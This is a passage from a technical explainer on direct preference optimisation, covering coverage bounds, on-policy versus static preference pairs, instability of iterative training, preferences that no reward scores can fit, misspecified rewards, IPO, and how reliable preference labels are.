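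This spillover can produce good answers that appear in no pair. If some pairs favour accurate answers over inaccurate ones and others favour short answers over padded ones, a model may learn to write answers that are both accurate and short. In another simulation, Song and colleagues described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers and made the true reward a weighted sum of them. The pairs covered 50 responses and left out the best one. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, while the chosen responses in the data became less likely. This was possible because the covered responses varied in all 16 numbers, and the policy's scores depended on the same numbers as the reward.

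A real network has no such guarantee. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", probability shifted to "Yes". Training on the labels caused the shift, but the way the network represented the three words determined its direction. The data contained no comparison with "Yes" that could have reversed it.

### How much coverage do the guarantees require?

Song and colleagues asked what coverage a method needs before one can prove that its result will be close to optimal. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and pairs sampled from the reference model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

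$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response. One possible policy always gives the response that the reference model finds least likely, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With the roughly $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the constant can't be smaller than $10^{470}$.

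DPO needs this condition. If it holds, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable value of reward minus penalty is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses like those in the data. If it fails, a small error on the data does not limit the shortfall. The proof uses three responses, the third of which the reference model never produces. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the ideal policy gives the first two 70% and 30%. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01, the two probabilities drop to 63% and 27%, which leaves almost 10% for the third response. The model still ranks the first two correctly and by the right margin, but its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, and the third response could be arbitrarily bad.

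Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. A short argument shows why policies further away don't matter. The policy that is optimal for a learned reward model must do at least as well on reward minus penalty as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, therefore can't exceed its gain in reward. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, that gain is at most $2R$, and so

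$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

RLHF penalises the model as soon as it starts to write text that the reference model would hardly ever write. DPO has no equivalent limit, because it applies no penalty to fresh samples.

These are worst-case results. A language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence can't actually be infinite, but a guarantee with a constant of $10^{470}$ is useless in practice. The constant for local coverage can also be very large, and the bound for online methods holds only if the reward model is accurate on the reference model's outputs.

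The theory suggests a repair that needs no new labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on static pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The penalty keeps the model away from unfamiliar text, but nobody judges the fresh samples, so they provide no evidence about which of them are good.

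### Sampling new pairs from the model

Judgements of new responses require new pairs. On-policy DPO gets them from the model in training, in a repeated cycle:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have a labeller compare them, and keep a better one as chosen and a worse one as rejected.
3. Train the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. Sample again from the updated model.

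Researchers often use "iterative DPO" when each cycle uses a large batch of prompts, and "online DPO" when the model generates new pairs at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the second version. Some papers use "online" for both.

People can't label pairs at that pace, so the labeller is usually a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. This means on-policy DPO brings back the separate scorer that DPO had made unnecessary. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that if the labeller's preferences differ from the true ones, the model will converge to the labeller's.

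The same paper explains why fresh samples can make learning much faster. After one round, the model is somewhat closer to the ideal policy. Its next samples then include more of the responses that the ideal policy would give, and labels on those responses are more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of policies with correct Bradley-Terry labels. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, static pairs from the starting model may have to number about

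$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is large if the starting model covers the ideal policy poorly. On-policy sampling needs about as many pairs as the larger of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad C \log \frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

where $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting model. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 static pairs against 3,000 on-policy ones. Both figures still contain $C$. A model that almost never produces a good answer will almost never sample one for the labeller to prefer.

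Kim, Bai and colleagues calculated the speed of convergence exactly for a toy problem in which each response is a single number. The reward is highest at a target value, and the model's responses follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. Each round takes the previous round's model as its new reference model. If the pairs can include every possible response, the distance between the centre of the curve and the target shrinks after $t$ rounds to this fraction of its original size:

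$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma^2}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the fraction is 4.8% after one round and 0.5% after ten. The variance shrinks to the same fraction of its original value, so the model eventually gives nearly the same response every time. This is ideal when there is one right answer, but it is a drawback when people's preferences differ.

A common practice is to sample several responses and put the best of them into the pair. While the model is far from the target, this strengthens the gradient and increases the curvature of the loss, both of which help training. Near the target, the curvature is lower than with ordinary sampling, because the best response is then close to the centre of the curve and differs less from the others.

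To test the idea on a language model, Kim, Bai and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model. The resulting model beat one trained with DPO on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round with new samples, it won 58.6%, although by then it had also received more training.

### When on-policy pairs help

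The case for on-policy data began with experiments, and Song and colleagues describe two from 2024. In the first, Tang and colleagues repeatedly found that online methods outperformed offline ones. They tested several explanations and concluded that on-policy sampling was indispensable. In the second, Tajwar and colleagues separated the effects of data, loss and sampling, and recommended combining a contrastive loss such as DPO's with fresh samples.

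Kim, Yun and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison on Reddit summaries. They trained one copy of a Pythia model for five on-policy rounds and another for five passes over the pairs from the first round alone. Both copies started with samples from the same model, labelled by the same reward model. The on-policy copy improved greatly, while the static copy stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

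They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with three passes over static data and to 45.4% with three on-policy rounds. The on-policy model's advantage was mostly in these comparisons. The two models scored practically the same on a test of general knowledge, and the static model did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

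On-policy pairs don't help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on UltraFeedback responses or on their own samples, and used the same small preference model to label both. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates after one round.

| Model | Before DPO | Static pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
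| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (after SFT) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on static pairs first and then on its own samples (on-policy), compared with 23.8% after two static rounds and 19.2% after two on-policy rounds. This agrees with the theory that on-policy learning needs adequate coverage at the start, since a weak model's samples may contain few good answers.

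But quality alone doesn't explain the order. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's score only to 13.5%, about the same as Zephyr's own samples did. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it to 29.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses to learn what the labeller prefers, and later benefits more from good ones.

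One proposed test for choosing between on-policy and static data uses the preference model to compare responses from the model being trained with those in the static dataset. Training then uses whichever source wins more often. The test picked the better source in most cases but failed for Zephyr after one on-policy round. Zephyr's own samples won 58% of the comparisons, but static pairs then improved it by 8.5 points and on-policy pairs by only 5.5.

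Developers can also mix the two kinds of data. Pan and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback prompts, adding rejected responses sampled from the model. They compared a dataset whose chosen responses scored well under a reward model with one whose chosen responses scored poorly.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
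|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Making 10% of the data on-policy added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses were good but only 1.9 when they were poor, and raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. Pan and colleagues infer that on-policy data amplify the quality of the existing data and can't make up for poor chosen responses. Their experiment fits that explanation, since fresh rejected responses improve coverage of the model's mistakes without supplying better answers. But the scores without on-policy data match those of two datasets elsewhere in the paper that also differ in their rejected responses, so the quality of the chosen responses may not be the only reason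 for the smaller gain.

### When repeated rounds go wrong

Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% on-policy data because earlier studies had reported instability with larger shares. A high share isn't always harmful, since Llama-3 improved in every round of fully on-policy DPO run by Sun's and Yun's teams. The danger comes from a feedback loop in which each round's model determines the data for the next.

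*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop mainly for IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared-error loss. Under IPO, a response gains according to how often it beats the other sampled responses, so it matters how often each response appears, as well as whether it appears at all.

Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If 80% of the samples are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, A wins 58.5% of its comparisons and B wins 85.5%. IPO then ranks B above A, even though people prefer A to both B and C. If only 10% of the samples are C, A ranks slightly ahead of B. This reversal cannot happen when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

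Chen, He and colleagues prove that heavily on-policy sampling combined with large updates can fail in two ways over many rounds. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can oscillate. When it mostly produces rock, paper wins the comparisons, so the next model mostly produces paper, and then scissors starts to win. If preferences form a consistent order, the model can instead collapse onto very few responses. The researchers find similar behaviour in DPO and identify settings that keep the process stable.

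Replacing the reference model after every round makes collapse more likely. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that if each round fully optimises the same reward against the previous round's model, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7 after one round and by 148 after five. They recommend measuring every round against the original model instead. In their tests, REBEL, a related method that updates its reference model, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. DPO with a fixed reference model was still improving in its third round, when they stopped.

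*TPMM-DPO* (2026) lists noisy labels and repeated reference updates as conditions under which iterative DPO becomes unstable, often in the form of over-optimisation. A static dataset has a fixed number of mistaken labels, but in an on-policy loop a labeller's consistent mistake also affects which responses the model samples, and so which pairs the labeller judges next.

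## Could perfect labels remove the limits?

With perfect, unlimited preference labels, developers would know exactly what share of people prefer one response to another, for every prompt and every pair of responses. Label noise and gaps in coverage would disappear, but DPO could still settle on the wrong model, because one score per response can't describe every pattern of preference, and a language model's weights can't express every pattern of scores.

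### Preferences that no scores can fit

DPO gives each response one implicit reward and predicts preferences from the differences between these rewards. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. This might happen if A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, C is friendlier than A, and people judge each pair by its most obvious difference. No three rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

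The best-fitting scores are equal. At that point, the comparison with B pushes A's score up, the comparison with C pushes it down by the same amount, and the same holds for the other two responses. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. A predictor that could give each pair its own probability would predict 70% and reach

$$-0.7 \log 0.7 - 0.3 \log 0.3 = 0.611$$

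Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. DPO gives each response a single implicit reward, so it can't represent this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, its best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% preference on every pair, for an average log loss of 0.693. No model can get below 0.611, since 30% of people disagree with the majority on every pair. More labels can't close the gap of 0.082, because the labels are already exact. Equal implicit rewards also mean equal log ratios between the trained model and the reference model, so DPO leaves the odds between the three responses as they were in the reference model.

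Preferences can be impossible to fit exactly even when they follow a clear order. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, again 70% of the time each. Fitting the first two preferences requires A to lead B, and B to lead C, by a score of $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85. A must then lead C by 1.69, which implies a preference of 84% instead of 70%. The best compromise predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. It ranks all three correctly, and its average loss is only 0.008 above the minimum, about a tenth of the gap in the cycle. This pattern can arise without anyone being inconsistent, and does so whenever 70% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, B, A.

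A separate reward model has the same weakness. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the best-fitting scores exist and are finite. In the cycle, ideal reinforcement learning would also leave the odds between the three responses unchanged.

### Measuring the misfit

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduce a measure of how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $f(y, y')$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. For any three responses, the curl is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

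$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1, y_2, y_3) = f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1)$$

If every response has a score, each term is a difference between two scores, and the three differences sum to zero. The curl is 2.54 for the cycle above and 0.85 for the consistent order. Triangle-curl, written $\mathcal{I}$, is the squared curl averaged over prompts and over three independently drawn responses to each prompt. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

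Wills and colleagues use it to bound the excess loss, which is the lowest loss DPO can reach minus the lowest loss any predictor can reach:

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\,E + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}$$

Here $E$ is the mean squared error the network can achieve in matching the ideal score differences. The lower bound applies only if all true preferences and all the model's predictions lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

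In the cycle, three independent draws yield three different responses with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero otherwise, so $\mathcal{I}$ is 1.44. With $E$ at zero and $\delta$ just under 0.3, the bounds are about 0.022 and 0.060. The actual excess is 0.055, less than the earlier 0.082 because a third of independently drawn pairs compare a response with itself. The bounds are much less informative when some preferences are lopsided. With $\delta = 0.01$, the upper bound is at least 2,500 times the lower.

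A larger network can shrink $E$ towards zero, but it doesn't change $\mathcal{I}$, which depends only on people's preferences and on which responses the data compare. Score differences still sum to zero around every triangle, however large the network is.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer model can fit worse. They split the excess loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no scores can fit. A finer representation of the responses reduces the embedding loss but can expose more cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), which raises the agreement cost.

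Their own example suggests a milder conclusion. Three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next by a two-thirds majority. A coarse representation that merges two of the responses hides this cycle, but it gives the same best-fitting scores and total loss as a finer one that reveals it. In general, a finer representation can reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so with perfect labels and exact fitting it can't raise the lowest attainable loss, although it can turn embedding loss into agreement cost.

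### Pooling people who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine many people's judgements, and the combined preferences can form a cycle even if each person's are consistent. In Condorcet's paradox, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, when there are no ties, scores can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle.

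This is also the strongest cycle that people with consistent rankings can produce. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three comparisons, so the three majorities can't average more than 66.7%. The 70% cycle would require some people whose own judgements are circular.

Pooling can also cause trouble without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate when every pair is equally common, according to a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Dong and colleagues cite. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher score, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the aim is to find the majority's favourite, which is A, or a response that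 nobody ranks last, which is B.

Exact percentages also don't measure how much each person cares. Suppose 90% of people find A slightly better, by half a point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 10% find B better by ten points. A wins about 56% of comparisons, because people with a weak preference often choose the other response. DPO therefore favours A, although B is better by 0.55 points on average. With only two responses, the scores fit the pooled preferences perfectly, so triangle-curl is zero and can't reveal the problem.

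One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which estimates a preference probability for each pair of responses instead of a score for each response. Two copies of the model are then trained against each other, each to produce the response that people would prefer. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of this game, which assumes a negligible KL penalty, the model always gives the response that beats every other, if there is one. In the 60–40 example, that would be A. If no response beats every other, the model mixes several, and in the 70% cycle it would give each a third of the time.

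*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case when people's preferences differ. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF's guarantee is worse, and its loss can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. These worst-case results don't predict the loss on a typical dataset.

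### How common are these patterns?

Researchers know little about how large these errors are in real preference data. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Real opinions are not random mixtures, so the share in real data could be higher or lower.

They also prove that a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their proof uses the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. This is weaker evidence against scores than it seems, because the cycles come from polling a limited panel and would disappear with the unlimited labels assumed here. Under the Luce model, the share of a very large population that prefers one response to another equals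 the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Also, a single cycle among thousands of responses may affect very few comparisons.

Dong and colleagues tested their decomposition on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot replies. In all three, the agreement term rose as the representation became finer, which suggests that real preferences do not fit a single scale. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which must partly reflect how they fitted the scores, because a finer representation can always copy a coarser one. For DPO, they applied the measure to a fixed policy and did not train a language model on each representation.

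Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work. Ordinary DPO datasets are poorly suited to it because they usually contain only one pair of responses per prompt, and a triangle requires three responses that people have compared with one another. Each comparison would also require many judgements, since a single label isn't enough to distinguish a 70% preference from an 84% one.

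### When the model can't express the right scores

Even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the language model may be unable to represent the true rewards. DPO's derivation assumes that the language model can produce any set of probabilities, but a real one has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does in this situation. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, $p^*$ the true preference probabilities, $p_r$ the probabilities that a reward $r$ predicts, and $n_{y,y'}$ the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$. DPO finds

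$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_r(y \succ y')\big)$$

This is a weighted projection in which DPO picks the reward in the expressible set $\mathcal{R}$ whose predictions are closest to the true preferences, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. DPO finds the true reward whatever the counts if that reward is in $\mathcal{R}$ and the comparisons link all the responses. The counts matter when the true reward is outside $\mathcal{R}$, because they determine which errors remain.

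In their example, tuning on perfect labels makes a model worse. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single weight, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The model starts at $\theta = 0$, where the probabilities are equal. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$.

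| Model | Response 1 (reward 1) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| After DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| After DPO, 1 against 3 ten times as common as each other pair | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |

In the last row, most of the data show that people prefer response 1 to response 3. The model can fit this only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely. Every label is accurate, and the reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage is as good as it can be. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$, because it optimises the average reward of the model's own responses.

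Balancing the counts doesn't always work. If the same model starts at $\theta = 2$, it gives response 1 about 87% of the time. DPO on equally common pairs then moves $\theta$ in the right direction, but most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3. The average reward therefore falls from about 0.90 to 0.87. Gopalan explains in his talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that there is no general way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

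The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. These numbers may absorb only the parts of the reward that wouldn't affect the RLHF solution. In the example, a small RLHF update starting from equal probabilities depends only on the difference between the first two rewards. AuxDPO can therefore split the true rewards like this:

$$(1,\, 2,\, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0)$$

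The model can express the first part by setting $\theta = -0.5$, and the added numbers account for the second. All three preferences now fit exactly, so the counts no longer matter, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, rising to 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

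These are large gains, but they don't show that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. The theory assumes a beta far above the usual 0.1. A model with 8 billion weights can probably also fit every pair in an ordinary dataset. If so, the only added numbers that strictly satisfy the constraint may be zeros, and the practical version of AuxDPO enforces the constraint only through a penalty. The mismatch between weights and rewards is certain when the data cover all possible responses, but nobody has measured how much it reduces performance on the datasets developers use.

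### Near-unanimous preferences

The analysis by Wills and colleagues excludes unanimous preferences because their log-odds are infinite. Azar and colleagues show that these preferences cause a separate problem for DPO, because no margin between the two responses is large enough to fit them, whatever the value of beta. A single label per pair has the same effect, since it makes any preference look unanimous. Perfect labels would correct this false appearance of agreement, but the problem would remain where people really are unanimous.

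The problem begins well before agreement reaches 100%, because log-odds rise steeply near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 91%. The pairs with the most obvious answers therefore pull DPO furthest from the reference model, even though the model may learn the least from them.

IPO avoids this by changing what counts as reward. Its objective is the probability that people prefer the model's response to one from the distribution that supplied the pairs, minus a KL penalty with strength $\tau$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some force. For one pair, the loss is proportional to

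$$\Big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log ratios of the chosen and the rejected response. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, many labels on that pair average out to a target gap of $(p - 0.5)/\tau$. DPO's target is the log-odds of $p$ divided by $\beta$. The table compares them with both settings at 0.1, although the two scales are not equivalent.

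| Share preferring the first response | Target gap in DPO | Target gap in IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 5.0 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

At 99% agreement, DPO multiplies the odds between the two responses by about $10^{20}$, compared with about 134 for IPO. With unanimous preferences and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, DPO would choose the better one every time at any $\beta$, while IPO would choose it 62% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$.

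IPO limits only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this doesn't keep each response close to its original probability, so IPO, like DPO, allows likelihood displacement. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. In later summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO models declined less than DPO models as training went on, which is better evidence that the bounded target helps real language models.

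## How reliable are preference labels, and what ceiling does that set?

Preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, which may come from a paid contractor, an expert, a language model or a fixed rule. Another labeller would often have chosen the other response. How often this happens depends on the labellers and on how much the two responses differ.

### How often labellers agree

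Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors and gave them written instructions, but pairs of contractors still agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

In the original DPO experiments, people agreed more often when the two responses differed clearly in quality. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. When one summary came from DPO and the other from PPO at its best setting, two volunteers agreed 65% of the time. When both came from PPO but one was clearly worse because it used more random sampling, they agreed 87% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other, in 67% to 70% of the close comparisons and 85% or 86% of the easy ones, depending on its instructions.

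Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score research proposals. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

A fixed rule, by contrast, always gives the same pair the same label, even if the rule is a bad one. This is true of a program that checks a mathematical answer and of the Olmo 3 rule that the larger model's response wins.

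### What "20 to 40% noise" measures

Papers on preference training often put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites seven earlier studies for this range and applies it to both human and language-model labellers. It counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so the range is not an error rate. Ouyang's contractors disagreed on about 27% of comparisons, and Rafailov's volunteers disagreed on 35% of the close ones. Both figures fall within the range, although nobody had shown that any of those labels were wrong.

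Disagreement alone isn't enough to determine how many labels are mistaken. In one hypothetical dataset, 80% of people prefer the first response in every pair and nobody makes a mistake. In another, everyone prefers the first response, but each labeller presses the wrong button 20% of the time. Two labellers disagree on 32% of pairs in both datasets ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), and if each person labels only one pair, no statistic can distinguish the datasets. Cleaning up the "noise" would correct mistakes in the second dataset but erase the views of a fifth of the people in the first.

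Developers need extra information to tell slips from real differences in preference. They can ask the same person the same question twice, since a slip is less likely to recur than a real preference, or ask people to explain their choices. Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing their disagreements in pairs, then used language models to help classify the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
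|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and missing knowledge account for 32% of the disagreements, and more careful work could have prevented much of that. Another 21% come from differences in what the researchers valued, where neither need be wrong. The largest group, differing expectations about a technique, is harder to classify as error, because one researcher may well prove correct but neither can know which when they label the pair. These shares come from ten people on one unusually difficult task, so we can't use them to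 estimate how much of the disagreement in ordinary chat data is error.

### Error, disagreement and bias

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response and each label flips with probability $\eta$, the share of labels favouring that response becomes

$$\tilde p = p + (1 - 2p)\,\eta$$

Liang and colleagues show that an optimal DPO model learns the preference reflected in the labels, including their errors. With 30% of labels flipped, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. At a beta of 0.1, the target gap between the log ratios for the first pair shrinks from 22.0 to 6.6. The favoured response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip, so more labels can make up for the errors. Distinguishing 54% from an even split takes about six times as many labels as distinguishing 60%. Errors in a fixed dataset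 can't be offset this way, and researchers measure their effect by flipping some labels on purpose.

More labels give a better estimate of how people divide, but they don't remove real disagreement, and DPO learns the pooled percentages. Knowing more about the labeller can help, however. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. A model given only the prompt and the two responses can predict at most 60% of the labels, whereas one also given each person's taste could predict all of them. Knowing a person's taste would not help predict their random mistakes.

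Systematic bias can make labels both more consistent and less accurate. Suppose each pair contains a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one, and 80% of labellers choose the polished one. Collecting another 10,000 labels would only give a more precise estimate of that 80%. If the bias strengthens until 95% choose the polished answer, agreement between two labellers rises from 68% to about 90%, while the share of correct labels falls from 20% to 5%.

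In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for biases of this kind in their judge, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They altered the answers of a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had the judge compare them with the same baseline answers as before. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the Llama model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic, irritating tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, reduced it by 96%.

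The comparison is somewhat uneven because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact, which the judge may not have known was wrong. People would probably mark down an obnoxious answer too. Even so, a model trained on this judge's labels would learn much more about tone than about accuracy.

Unaltered answers showed a similar pattern. Feuer and colleagues asked the judge for an overall preference and separate preferences on five criteria, on a scale where GPT-4's baseline answers score 50. The Llama model scored 68 overall, 74 for completeness and 73 for style, but only 54 for correctness. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is weak by current standards, and newer judges may catch more factual errors.

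High agreement between a language-model judge and people doesn't rule out a shared bias. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses such a judge, and scores on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. They also compared both with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, while the human votes had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Eight models are too few to establish that people track correctness better than the judge does. But the judge matched human votes much more closely than either set of known answers, and a shared preference for a certain style of answer could produce that pattern.

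### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict a new label. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen labeller prefers the first response in a pair. The best prediction is whichever response the majority prefers, and it is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The highest possible agreement with fresh labels is the average over pairs:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\, 1-p)\big]$$

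Wills and colleagues prove this for every predictor that uses only the prompt and the two responses. A model trained with DPO is such a predictor if we count the response with the higher implicit reward as its choice.

Two randomly chosen labellers agree less often than this, because either may hold the minority view. Their average agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

If labellers split 90/10 on half the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, the ceiling is the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. Two labellers would agree on 82% of the first half and 52% of the second, or 67% overall. A model that matched a fresh label 70% of the time would agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but would still be 5 points below the ceiling.

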